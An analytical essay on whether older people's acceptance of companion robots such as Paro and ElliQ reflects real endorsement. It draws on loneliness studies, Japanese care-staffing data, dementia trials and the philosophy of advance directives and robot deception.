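Good evidence shows that talking to a machine can make people feel less lonely for a while. Experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did. Erik Hermann, a marketing scholar quoted by Stanford Social Innovation Review, considers this the first rigorous causal evidence that such apps reliably give "momentary relief". The month-long trial found no lasting benefit, but the findings are compatible, because an app can relieve loneliness each time someone uses it without making that person less lonely in the long term.

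The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that this relief matters. He and three co-authors argued in "In Praise of Empathic A.I." that artificial companions may in some ways be better company than many real people. In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (2025), Bloom worries more about what people in general would lose if they never felt lonely, because loneliness, like pain, normally prompts people to do something about its cause. But he makes an exception for those who cannot act on it, especially some people who are old or cognitively impaired. He considers their loneliness needless suffering and calls comforting them "simply humane".

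This is a strong argument for letting a lonely resident have a robot, but a weaker one for doing nothing more, because other people can act on her loneliness even if she can't. A manager can change the staff rota, and her family can visit. If the robot stops her complaining, they may not realise that they should. The nursing-home carer in Osaka did not notice how much a resident relied on her robot until it was gone. Doctors relieve pain while they look for its cause, and a home could similarly provide a robot and keep recording how often each resident has human company.

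Muldoon and Parke's *Cruel companionship* (2025) is much more critical of artificial company. It argues that companion apps can make people dependent on a product that cannot meet their need for a reciprocal relationship. The apps encourage users to confide and reward them with constant affirmation, which makes it harder to stop. The company has all the control and can change a companion's personality or add charges without the user's consent. Some users turn to the app instead of other people and lose practice at human relationships. Companies therefore profit from prolonging the loneliness they promise to relieve, which Muldoon and Parke call the engagement–wellbeing paradox.

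Their argument concerns commercial apps for adults, and it describes a risk without estimating how many users it affects. It applies only partly to care robots. A company that charges a monthly subscription has a reason to keep people attached, but a nursing home that owns a Paro does not earn more when residents stroke it for longer. An 82-year-old is also more likely to lose the opportunity to make friends than the skill, particularly if her home treats the robot as a reason to cut visits.

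Bloom shares part of this concern. In the interview *Paul Bloom: Maybe there's a place for AI companions*, he says that people benefit from friends who disagree with them and don't listen to every story, and he worries that flattering machines do psychological damage. He disagrees with Muldoon and Parke mainly about what to compare the machine with. The relief it brings is a gain for someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone, but may be a loss for someone who would otherwise have phoned a friend. A study of companion robots should therefore record how much human contact people have before and after they get one.

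Some developers say they design against dependence. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) examines the ethical guidance that Intuition Robotics wrote for its tabletop companion, ElliQ. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, led the work, but two of the seven authors work for Intuition Robotics, one as chief executive. The team analysed company documents and did not interview users, so the paper is much stronger evidence of what the company intends than of how people live with the robot.

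The company uses "authenticity" to mean that ElliQ never pretends to be human and reminds users that it is a robot if they seem confused. The guidance also limits how many conversations ElliQ can start each day, requires it to encourage contact with other people, and prohibits using the relationship to sell things. Berlinger and colleagues conclude that companion robots should "time-limit engagement" to avoid overdependence.

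These rules address several of Muldoon and Parke's objections, but they leave gaps. A daily limit on how often ElliQ speaks first does not limit how long a lonely person can talk to it. None of the code's six principles covers what happens to a user who loses the robot. That could matter in Washington State, where Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, began paying for ElliQ in 2026. A user whose funding ended could lose the robot without choosing to.

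### A fair removal test

Other people have already lost machines they were fond of through a company's decision. Knox and colleagues mention that Japanese owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, held mourning ceremonies after repair services ended. Some users also mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT's main interface. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) points out that there is still little research on such losses.

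Grief is good evidence that something mattered to a person, but poor evidence that they would have been better off if they had never had it, since people also grieve for husbands, dogs and houses that made their lives better. Knox and colleagues judge harm by comparing a person's life with a companion to the life they would have had without it, or with a better-designed one. A removal test instead compares life with the robot to life just after losing it. A widow may be worse off in the month after her husband's death than if they had never met, but that would not show that the marriage was bad for her.

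Little or no distress at losing a robot is just as ambiguous, because the robot may have been worthless to the person, or they may have a telephone that does the same job.

A more informative test for the resident would combine removal with Elster's reversal test. She would spend some time without the robot while getting two visits a week, and some while getting five. If she misses the robot with two visits but not with five, it was mainly a substitute for company. If she misses it even with five, either it gives her something that visits don't or she has come to need it. A record of her loneliness and mood from before the robot came would help show which. The home should also wait several weeks before the last measurement, because most of the people in Osaka said their loneliness passed within a week.

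Such a test can leave people lonely for a month or more, as happened to three of the 13 people in Osaka. A home should not put a resident through that just to find out what she meant. It could learn something when the robot goes away for repair, or ask her to try a fortnight without it and let her end the trial whenever she likes. Having that control may make the loss easier. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed online communities of AI companion users, found more closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves. If the resident asks for the robot back, staff should return it and ask what she missed. A radio might do almost as well if she missed having the news read aloud, but she may need a visitor more than the robot if she missed having someone ask about her day.

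## Acceptance where human care is scarce

A resident who needs a visitor more than a robot may still ask for the robot because the home has no visitor to send. Her acceptance of the robot can then rise while her opinion of it stays the same. For example, she might rate an evening 8 out of 10 with an unhurried visit from a carer, 5 with the robot, 4 with a visit from a carer who is already late for the next room, and 2 alone.

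| What she could have instead of the robot | Her rating of it | Her rating of the robot | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unhurried visit | 8 | 5 | The visit |
| A rushed visit | 4 | 5 | The robot, by one point |
| Nobody | 2 | 5 | The robot, by three points |

As her options shrink, she first refuses the robot, then chooses it, then chooses it by a wider margin. She still wants the unhurried visit most and knows why she is taking the robot, so this is not an adaptive preference. Her choice is sensible, but it shows only that she prefers the robot to her remaining alternatives.

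### How a question sets the comparison

The same woman would say no if an interviewer asked whether she would like a robot for company instead of a carer, but yes if the interviewer asked about evenings when no carer is free. If the interviewer asks only whether she would accept a companion robot, she has to supply the alternative herself, and will probably think of evenings when she has no carer. A survey that repeated this question every few years could record rising acceptance just because care was getting scarcer. The Japanese nursing-home choice experiment avoided this problem by describing both homes.

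When people judge machine care without being told the alternative, they assume one, and their assumptions differ. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The 123 participants were older people, unpaid carers such as relatives, and paid carers. They discussed four fictional people living at home with Care-O-bot, a mobile robot that gives reminders and uses its arm to fetch things.

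One French unpaid carer compared the robot with a home help who comes for two or three hours a week, and pointed out that a robot can work ten hours a day. A British unpaid carer suggested that users sign an agreement to have the robot "instead of going into a care home". An older participant compared the robot with a person "you can talk about anything to", and thought it fell short. Someone who dreads care homes might gladly sign the agreement and still think the robot falls short of a person they can talk to.

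### How short of carers Japan is

Japan will have to add 570,000 care workers between 2022 and the 2040 fiscal year, or about 32,000 a year, to meet the need its prefectures expect. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第９期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について* adds up the prefectures' estimates, which come to about 2.72 million workers in fiscal 2040, compared with the 2.15 million who were working in 2022. Reports on elder care in Japan often call the 570,000 a shortage, but it is not a forecast of empty posts. Fewer posts than that will be empty if recruitment goes well, and more will be if the workforce shrinks.

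According to ARC Watching's *介護事業での人材確保実行策の検討状況* (2025), a company research bulletin, Japan had about 2.126 million care workers in fiscal 2023, 29,000 fewer than the year before. Providers have also been making fewer home visits, in cities as well as in mountain villages and on islands, mainly because they lack staff.

Shiga Prefecture's *介護人材の確保・定着・育成について* estimates that the prefecture will need 27,800 care workers in 2040 but have 18,800, leaving about a third of the posts empty. Many people in Shiga would then be judging robots against having very little human care.

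### Whether robots reduce the number of carers

Robots could cause some of this scarcity if care homes bought them and then employed fewer people. Comparing staffing in homes with and without robots cannot show whether this happens, because larger homes and homes with a human resources manager are more likely to buy robots, and homes that struggle to hire may be too.

Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, used regional subsidies to get around this problem. From 2015, Japan's prefectures could spend part of a central government fund on robots for nursing homes, typically paying half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. For 2017, some prefectures planned to subsidise more than one robot per nursing home and others planned none. If they set these numbers for reasons unrelated to staffing, the subsidies worked almost like a random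 push to buy robots, which Stanford University calls a "geographic nudge". Researchers can then attribute staffing differences to the robots if they vary with the number of subsidised robots planned per home.

The assumption is plausible. Job markets looked similar in prefectures with and without subsidies, and Eggleston and colleagues also allowed for other local schemes to recruit care workers. But prefectures keen on robots could also have helped their nursing homes in ways the data do not record.

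The study covered 857 nursing homes in 2017, of which 26 percent had at least one robot. In a simple comparison, homes with robots had 3 to 8 percent more staff. This may understate the effect because homes that cannot find workers turn to robots. Using the subsidies, Eggleston and colleagues estimated that adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28 percent, nurses by 39 percent and all staff by about 26 percent. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

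These effects are surprisingly large. The average home employed 42 care workers, so a 28 percent increase is about 12 more people, and the most common robots were monitoring systems. All of the growth was among non-regular staff, who have flexible or temporary contracts, fewer benefits and often part-time hours. Their number roughly doubled, while the number of regular staff did not change significantly. Revenue did not grow significantly either, so homes may have been dividing a similar number of paid hours among more people.

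Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours worked and accept that the number of full-time equivalent staff may not have changed. Residents may have had more time with carers, or the same amount of time split among more carers whom they knew less well.

The evidence on quality of care is also indirect. Eggleston and colleagues did not measure how residents fared, but reason that quality was probably not damaged, and may have improved, because homes had more nurses per resident and less trouble keeping staff. They also cite a later study by some of the same researchers, in which residents of homes with robots had fewer pressure ulcers and were restrained less often. That study was correlational, so better care may already have been more common in homes that buy robots.

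Staffing figures can also miss a loss of human contact. Eggleston and colleagues mention a Japanese government survey in which 32 percent of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced visits to residents' rooms. A resident who sleeps badly may be glad of fewer visits at night, but one who is awake and lonely may miss them. Only 2.8 percent of the homes had a robot for communication, so the study can't show how buying one affects evening visits.

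### Robots that homes stopped using

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home he calls Sakura, which had 80 residents with an average age of 89. The home tried three robots for six weeks each: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a robot seal; and Pepper, a humanoid that helped with recreation. Wright published a book about care robots, *Robots Won't Save Japan*, in 2023.

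In an earlier article, Wright concludes that the robots gave staff more tasks, made parts of the job less skilled and raised costs. In *Relatives and Robots*, he told Danely that somebody had to clean, store, update and move the machines. Although more than 80 percent of the care workers reported back pain, they rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots. They wanted to care for people with their own hands, and one said it moved residents "like a piece of luggage". They did not object to technology in general. The home kept its records on iPads and eventually adopted robot vacuum cleaners for a job nobody wanted.

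Sakura was only one home, but its experience seems to be common. Wright also interviewed manufacturers, as well as managers and staff at several other homes that had bought robots. He found substantial evidence that staff and residents largely stopped using the machines within a few months. For *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan* (2021), Vogt and König visited four homes in 2019 and found that they were introducing robots only reluctantly. Record-keeping software saved staff more time than robots did. Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) describes a Pepper robot slumped in the corner of a care facility. The robot later led an exercise class while a human handler performed the same movements beside it.

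Wright's study and the nursing-home survey by Eggleston and colleagues looked at different things, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Most of the robots in the survey were monitors or lifting aids, and Sakura did not try a monitor. The survey also measured whether a home had adopted a robot, which does not show how often anyone used it. Managers may also see benefits that staff do not. In a separate survey by Eggleston and colleagues, more than 85 percent of over 700 managers agreed that lifting robots reduce the physical burden on workers, but the staff with sore backs at Sakura did not want one.

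Neither study found that robots allowed a home to manage with fewer people, but both give reason to doubt the quality of the jobs. Wright feared that robots would make care work less secure and make it easier to bring in migrant workers on poor terms. The added jobs in the nursing-home study were indeed all on non-regular contracts, although adopting robots did not appear to cause homes to hire more immigrants.

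A robot can reduce human company even if no carer loses their job. If a carer spends ten minutes fetching, cleaning and charging a robot, residents lose ten minutes with that carer. The loss may be worthwhile if the robot then keeps someone happy for an hour, but the care home should count those ten minutes when it works out what the robot has added.

### Better than nothing

People who defend companion robots in these conditions often argue that a robot is better than nothing. If a resident is lonely in the evening, no carer can come, and a robot would relieve some of her loneliness, then withholding it would make her worse off and help nobody. The resident may well accept this argument, since it does not require anyone to believe that a robot is as good as a person.

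It does require that no carer could have come. A Paro costs about $6,000, and Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, or about $9.65 at the exchange rate Eggleston and colleagues use. The price of one Paro would pay a carer for about 620 hours, enough for three half-hour visits a week for almost eight years. This estimate leaves out recruitment and other employment costs, and several residents can share a Paro. The money is also no use if nobody applies for the job, but if somebody would, the home is choosing between a robot and visits from a carer.

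Critics can also object that the shortage is a political choice. The Japanese government sets the prices that nursing homes receive for publicly insured care, which limits what they can pay staff. In 2017, care workers' average hourly wage was only 63 yen above the average minimum wage. By 2024, according to ARC Watching, they earned 83,000 yen a month less than the average for all industries. In the UK, Draper and Sorell report, spending on home care fell by 19.4 percent between 2010/11 and 2013/14, and the number of older people receiving home care through their local authority fell by 15 percent. When people in such places accept a robot, they are comparing it with human care that governments have helped to limit.

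Immigration is another option that governments can restrict. Hundt (2024) argues in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* that immigration is politically complicated but technically feasible today, unlike a robot that can do a carer's job. Hopes for robots can help to keep immigration restricted. Vogt and König report that a senior member of Japan's governing party told one of them in 2006 that the country would not need foreign workers, because its success with robots and information technology would prevent a shortage of carers.

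Officials sometimes justify such a policy by saying that older Japanese people would not accept foreign carers. Wright questions this. Many of the robot engineers he met thought foreigners would struggle to fit into Japanese care, but far fewer of the carers and residents at Sakura agreed. Some carers complained that foreign colleagues would not know the traditional songs residents liked to sing, but teaching them the songs would be easier than finding 570,000 extra care workers in Japan.

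Still, Japan is seeking more human carers as well as robots. The ministry's plans include higher pay, training and foreign recruitment, and in 2019 the country introduced a new visa route that admits foreign care workers. According to Shiga Prefecture's figures, care workers' average pay across Japan rose by 19.6 percent between 2015 and 2024, compared with 7.7 percent for all industries. Yet the number of care workers fell in 2023. The working-age population is also shrinking, so better policy could reduce the shortage substantially without ending it.

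Even if political decisions were entirely to blame for the shortage, a person who needs company now could not wait for politicians to fix it. A pay rise that attracts new carers in five years may come too late for a woman of 89. Refusing her a robot to keep pressure on the government would make her suffer for a policy she did not choose.

This is a good reason to offer her the robot this evening, but it has no bearing on how many carers the home should try to employ next year. A home that uses robots as a stopgap should keep advertising the posts. Otherwise, staff will get used to fewer visits, and new residents will compare the robot with an empty room from the day they move in. Hundt cites a related warning from Wright's book that the quality of care could fall if cheap, barely adequate robots became the standard substitute for human work.

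### Whose acceptance leads to a purchase

Older people and their carers want different things from a robot. In Draper and Sorell's focus groups, most people gave priority to the older person's autonomy, except where there was a risk of serious harm. The groups differed over what to do when persuasion failed. Older people tended to think that the older person's wishes should then prevail. Unpaid carers relied heavily on persuasion but accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers also accepted that they could not force anyone but were less willing to make concessions.

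The disagreement was clearest in the case of Louis, a fictional 75-year-old who falls about once a week and doesn't want his robot to alert his family. Most people in every group wanted the robot to call for help if he could not get up, whatever he said. Some suggested a compromise, such as waiting ten minutes first. One British paid carer treated the alarm as a condition of staying at home, and would have told Louis that without it "we can't support you". Louis would probably accept the alarm on those terms to avoid a care home, so his acceptance would show very little about what he thought of the alarm.

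Company mattered more to the older people and unpaid carers than to the paid carers, who mainly said that a robot could not reproduce their own contact with clients. Many participants thought people should at least try to stay in touch with others, but also recognised that someone can be alone without being lonely. Frank, another of the fictional cases, is 89 and prefers his robot to neighbours and carers because he finds them interfering.

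Both kinds of carer expected older people to have trouble accepting a robot. This was not always true of the older participants, who took the robot's presence for granted and commented on what it should and should not do. A relative may therefore be wrong to decide against a robot because "Mum would never have it", or to buy one because she will get used to it.

The participants discussed imaginary cases, and Draper and Sorell do not claim that the results represent older people in general. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the people around a robot as a single user. Many participants thought it reasonable for whoever pays for the robot to take it back if the older person would not cooperate with it. An older person who knew this might follow the robot's instructions just to keep it, and her compliance would look like acceptance.

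In a care home, the manager usually decides what to buy. According to Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, some residents at Sakura did not mind the robots or actively welcomed them, especially Paro. The staff objected because they felt the machines interfered with the personal touch, and the manager decided that none of the robots had saved enough work. Someone counting purchases would record this as a rejection, even though some residents had been pleased.

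Staff do not always agree with each other either. A resident at Sakura whom Wright calls Ito became very fond of Paro and wanted to eat with it and take it to her room. Some carers thought Paro was good for her, but others were uneasy because she was talking to people less. Hundt objects that Wright's book does not explore Ito's point of view, and suggests that Paro may have given her relief, or an excuse to leave a noisy room. If so, taking it away to make her more sociable would have overridden a choice that nobody had understood.

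The opposite can happen with a bed sensor, which a home may install because it helps the night staff, whatever the residents think of it. A subsidy can also lead a home to buy a robot without changing anyone's opinion, which is why subsidies were so useful to Eggleston and colleagues. Sales figures and adoption rates therefore mostly show what managers and governments accept.

### Offering a real visit

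To find out whether scarcity explains residents' acceptance, a home has to restore the option of human care and see what they choose, as in Elster's reversal test. For three months, it could let each resident who has a robot choose every evening between half an hour with a carer, the robot, both or neither. The visits would have to be reliable and unhurried, because if carers were rushed, residents would still be choosing under a shortage of human care. Residents would also need to know that their visit took nothing away from anyone else, because some might otherwise refuse it out of consideration for the staff.

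A resident who had accepted the robot only because she lacked company would probably switch to the visits almost immediately, even if she still rated the robot as highly as before. Someone who had adapted to the shortage might take weeks to want visits again. A resident like Frank might keep choosing the robot throughout. His choice would be much better evidence that he approves of the robot than any answer he could have given while the home was short of staff.

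Prefectures could run the same trial on a larger scale with the fund that already pays for robots. They could assign homes by lot to receive money for evening visits, companion robots or both. In the homes with both, researchers would record which one each resident asked for and whether that changed over the following weeks.

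## Reading acceptance in people with dementia

An evening choice between a robot and a carer is a good test only for residents who understand the offer. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) cites studies indicating that at least half of the people in long-term care in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom have dementia. Researchers often test companion robots with people who have dementia. Of the 34 randomised trials that Kim and Jeon (2026) reviewed in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, 14 involved older people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment, more than any other group of patients.

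Someone with severe dementia may not understand that Paro, the robot seal, is a machine. She may be unable to picture a visit from a person to compare it with, and if asked about Paro, she may forget her answer within the hour. Her acceptance may therefore not reflect any informed endorsement.

This is not true of everyone with the diagnosis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* notes that a person may lose the ability to make complex medical decisions but still make everyday ones well. A resident with mild dementia can often say whether she likes a robot and why, so staff should ask her before trying to judge from her smiles.

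### What stands in for a considered answer

When a resident cannot explain what she thinks, staff and researchers rely on her behaviour and on her family.

| What they observe | What it can show | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| She smiles | She is enjoying the moment | She likes the person who brought the robot |
| She looks at it or touches it | It has caught her attention | Movement and noise attract attention even when they are unwelcome |
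| She talks to it | She wants to respond to it | She takes it for a live animal |
| She is less agitated | Her distress has eased | It has distracted her from a need that nobody has met |
| She agrees to hold it | She is willing to have it now | She usually goes along with what staff suggest |
| She pushes it away | She does not want it now | She is tired or in pain |
| A relative consents | The relative thinks it is acceptable | The relative is relieved that she has something to do |

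Smiles and calm matter for their own sake, whatever residents would think of the robot if they could assess it. But people with dementia may become agitated when they need something they cannot ask for, and calming them may not mean that the need has been met.

Assent is agreement from someone who may be unable to give full consent. In the Australian trial of Paro, Moyle and colleagues got written consent from participants who could give it and from the next of kin of the others. They also asked each participant for verbal assent at every session. Repeated asking suits people with poor memories, because a refusal on Wednesday counts even if they agreed on Monday.

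A "yes" is weaker evidence of endorsement when a person has little else to do. Before the trial, participants were mostly sitting, walking aimlessly, lying down or asleep. Someone in that position may accept whatever a friendly visitor puts in her lap. This doesn't have to mean she has adapted to losing something better, which she may not remember having had.

Staff can learn more by offering a choice. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* (Koh, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study in an Australian care home where staff brought two kinds of robot pet to each session and let the resident pick one. Residents chose cats and dogs, and nobody chose the bird. One woman who usually preferred dogs liked the robot cat better, so staff could not have predicted her choice from her usual preference. Another resident said that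 reaching out to pat the robot hurt her shoulder. If she had been unable to speak, staff might have thought she disliked the robot.

These residents could choose only between robots. A care home could instead offer a resident a robot cat, a soft toy or ten minutes with a carer, with all three in front of her so that she doesn't have to imagine any of them. If she chose the robot on most days, that would be good evidence that she currently prefers it, even though she could not justify her preference.

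Researchers can easily lose evidence of refusal by excluding the people who refuse. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) excluded residents in Japan who showed aversion to the robot Paro. Families had given consent, and staff then watched how the residents reacted. Excluding those who disliked the robot was kind to them, but it means the results describe only people who at least tolerated it.

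A relative's consent is evidence of the patient's own opinion only if the relative was trying to work out what the patient would have chosen if still able to decide, which is the legal standard of substituted judgement. Even then, the evidence is second-hand. Under the best-interests standard, relatives decide what would be good for the patient. Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, mention a son who said his father was not the type to cuddle a soft toy. That may have been true when the son was growing up but no longer true by the time his father was in the care home.

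### Paro against the same seal switched off

Moyle and colleagues ran their trial in 28 care homes in Queensland between June 2014 and May 2015. It included 415 people with dementia, with an average age of about 85. The researchers randomly assigned whole homes to one of three groups, because residents who share a lounge would otherwise have come across each other's robots. In nine homes, 138 people received the robotic seal Paro. In ten, 140 people received Paro with its robotic functions disabled, which made it a soft toy. The 137 people in the other nine homes received usual care.

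A research assistant handed over the robot seal three afternoons a week for ten weeks, gave the same short introduction each time, left, and came back for it after 15 minutes. In earlier studies, somebody had usually stayed to encourage the person, so it was hard to tell whether the robot or the human company had helped.

Assistants filmed the participants at intervals, and coders measured how much of the time each person looked at the seal, talked to it, or showed pleasure or other emotions. The table gives the average change from the 15 minutes before a session to the 15 minutes with the seal. The usual-care figures come from equivalent periods with no seal.

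| | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at Paro | 27.9 | 21.7 | 20.8 |
| Looking at the switched-off seal | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
| Pleasure with Paro | 6.2 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Pleasure with the switched-off seal | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Pleasure with usual care | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Paro's robotic functions clearly held people's attention. Over the ten weeks, people looked at Paro more than at the toy, by a moderate 0.61 standard deviations, and talked to it slightly more. But people will look at a seal that moves and makes noises whether or not they like it, so this is weak evidence of approval.

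Pleasure is better evidence. Paro produced significantly more pleasure than the switched-off seal in the first week, but not in week 5 or week 10. Its advantage over usual care shrank but lasted. Many participants had severe memory problems and may not have remembered earlier sessions, yet they seem to have grown used to Paro.

Paro also reduced agitation slightly compared with usual care, by 0.12 standard deviations on the video measure, but did not differ significantly from the toy. When care staff rated agitation by questionnaire, the three groups did not differ, though many staff failed to complete the form. The toy did not significantly outperform usual care on pleasure or agitation, so the robotic functions may add a little comfort that the trial could not distinguish from chance. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be enough when money is limited, and that Paro should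 not replace staff time.

Some people in the Paro group showed more anger than those receiving usual care in weeks 1 and 5. The videos showed that they were angry about the situation rather than the seal itself. In some cases, Paro had interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or somebody had taken it away. A resident who was angry that Paro was gone probably wanted to keep it, while one who was angry at being interrupted probably wanted to be left alone. Both get the same anger score, so researchers have to watch the recording to find out what the person wanted.

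*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* summarises a later analysis, which found that people with less cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro. These people are also the most likely to be able to say what they think of it.

### Newer trials and pooled results

The most recent Paro trial, by Inoue and colleagues, compared a one-hour session with the robot once a week to the same session three times a week, over one month. The pandemic stopped the trial early, so it covered 85 residents of Japanese group homes instead of the planned 147. Carers' ratings of their own burden improved by 3.3 points more in the group that had Paro three times a week. Residents' symptom severity improved by 2.0 points more in that group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

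Every resident in this trial had Paro, so the trial cannot show whether a soft toy would have worked as well. Care workers supplied the ratings and presumably knew how often the robot came. One of the researchers works at the institute that developed Paro. If the care workers did find their work easier, that is a benefit to them, but it does not show what residents thought.

Two recent reviews pooled the results of many trials and seem to disagree about which symptoms robots reduce. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that robots reduced agitation and anxiety but had no significant effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms, a broad category that includes delusions, apathy and depression. Kim and Jeon found a significant effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms but not on agitation.

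The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The estimated effects on agitation were almost the same, at 0.36 and 0.32 standard deviations, but Kim and Jeon calculated the uncertainty more cautiously. They also counted some agitation and anxiety scales as measures of neuropsychiatric symptoms. Their one significant result was fragile, because it lost significance when they left out any one of five of the six studies behind it. In one of those studies, the published table and text conflicted over whether patients' scores had gone up or down, and Kim and Jeon had to assume that symptoms had improved.

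The largest effect on these symptoms was in a four-month British trial of Joy for All pets, battery-powered cats and dogs that cost far less than Paro. So even if robotic functions help, they may not need to be very sophisticated.

Neither review found a significant improvement in quality of life. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* summarises another review that found the same, although robots improved people's mood by 0.43 standard deviations. These results are compatible, because a robot can make three short periods a week more pleasant without changing much about the rest of a person's life. A care home might reasonably think those periods worth having.

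### When present pleasure conflicts with an earlier refusal

Suppose Ruth, a retired engineer, told her children at 70 that robot pets for old people were an insult and she never wanted one. At 84 she has advanced dementia, and on most afternoons she strokes a Paro robot seal and hums to it. Her children have to decide whether to let this continue.

Philosophers have discussed such conflicts mainly in relation to life-prolonging treatment. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts the best-known case, from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student met Margo, a woman with advanced dementia who was among the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo had earlier signed a document refusing all but palliative treatment if she developed dementia.

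Dworkin argues that Margo's carers should follow the document. People care about having pleasant experiences, but they also have convictions about what makes their lives good as a whole. Only the earlier Margo could form such convictions and live by them, so her decisions keep their authority after she has lost that ability. A person's earlier decisions take precedence only when she has lost the capacity for autonomy altogether, not when she forgets a few things or can't follow a doctor's explanation.

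If Ruth has lost that capacity, Dworkin's argument seems to favour taking Paro away, but much depends on what she meant at 70. She may have been predicting that a robot would bore or upset her, which has turned out to be wrong. Or she may have meant that she would rather be lonely than take comfort from a machine, a conviction that her present pleasure does not refute. Her children may know which she meant. They should also consider whether she had ever held such a robot or had only heard of one.

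The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that people who make these decisions in advance cannot know what their lives with dementia will be like. She argues that their interests may change, and that carers should attend to the person now in their care. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* adds that respecting someone's autonomy means honouring only the desires they still have. On this view, Ruth should keep the robot as long as she enjoys it, because taking it away would deprive her of something she likes for the sake of an opinion she no longer holds.

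The same reasoning applies in reverse. If Ruth had loved robots all her life but now flinched whenever Paro moved, staff following Dresser's approach would remove it at once, even though she had enthusiastically asked for one at 70. Few people would insist that she keep it.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska also gives authority to the present person, but only if that person can still value things, which involves more than wanting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease who still holds on to family ties but is too confused to act on them without help. Jaworska thinks such values should guide the patient's care and other people should help the patient live by them.

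To apply this to Ruth, her carers would have to find out what she gets from stroking the seal. If the fur simply soothes her, that is a good reason to let her continue, but her enjoyment does not express a value. If she is looking after the seal because caring for animals still matters to her, that value has authority. But a machine only seems to need looking after, so visits from a real dog might serve that value better. If she gets upset whenever she learns that the seal is not alive, she may still value not being fooled, which would count against the robot on both Jaworska's view and Dworkin's.

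Much less is at stake for Ruth than for Margo. Her children can reverse their decision about Paro at any time, and she would feel the loss if they took it away. These are strong reasons to let her keep it unless she had a firm and informed conviction against it. They don't show that Ruth endorses the robot, because she said no when she could weigh the question and, although she enjoys the robot now, she can no longer weigh it.

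### The deception objection

Ruth's pleasure is harder to interpret if it depends on a false belief. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, argue in *In the hands of machines?* (2006) that robots cannot meet older people's social and emotional needs, and that it is unethical to try to replace real social contact with "robot simulacra". A robot that behaves affectionately feels no affection, so a person who feels cared for by it is mistaken. On their view, giving someone a robot to produce that feeling is close to deceiving them, and shows a lack of respect.

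Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intends it to, because its appearance and behaviour may lead them to believe that it has feelings or understands them. They consider such deception wrong when it causes harm, for example by encouraging people to rely on robots to care for vulnerable people. By this standard, fifteen minutes with a robot seal may be harmless, but it would be wrong to replace a resident's visitors with one.

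If Ruth would lose interest in Paro on learning that it was a machine, then she wants an animal, and her fondness for Paro is no evidence that she wants a robot.

One reply, which Bradwell and colleagues attribute to Wachsmuth, is that the illusion of a response to a person's feelings would be enough. This is plausible as a claim about comfort, but it does not answer the complaint about respect. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, argues that people's happiness is a poor guide to whether robots are caring for them well, because welfare also has objective elements. A contented resident could still lack recognition from other people.

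It is also unclear how much of the comfort depends on deception. Bradwell and colleagues cite research in which people treated Paro like a live pet although they knew it was a robot. Adults can similarly be moved by a film without believing it. In the Australian trial, the switched-off seal did not differ significantly from Paro in its effect on agitation, although it never responded to anyone. Some people with severe dementia may mistake even a soft toy for a live animal, but holding something soft could comfort them without that belief.

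Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) note in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* that human carers also deceive people with dementia, often using white lies or misdirection to provide necessary care. A carer might tell a frightened woman that her late husband is at work. Such lies are not right just because they are common, but a home that relies on them would be inconsistent if it forbade a robot seal on grounds of honesty. However, a carer can judge when a lie would be kind and stop if it causes distress, whereas a robot keeps up the same pretence with everyone.

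Staff can at least avoid adding to the deception. They can introduce Paro as a robot each time and see whether the resident still wants it. If she does on several days, her liking for it probably doesn't depend on thinking it is alive. She may not have understood or remembered what they told her, so this check works best in the earlier stages of dementia.

### What the public thinks about deception

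Surveys suggest that deception troubles the public less than it troubles ethicists. Bradwell and colleagues questioned 67 exhibition visitors who had handled Paro and three cheaper robot animals. When asked an open question about ethical concerns, 60 percent said they had none and 6 percent mentioned deception. When visitors rated a list of issues, they worried most about unequal access for people with less money. Fifty-eight percent said they would have bought one of the robots for an older relative.

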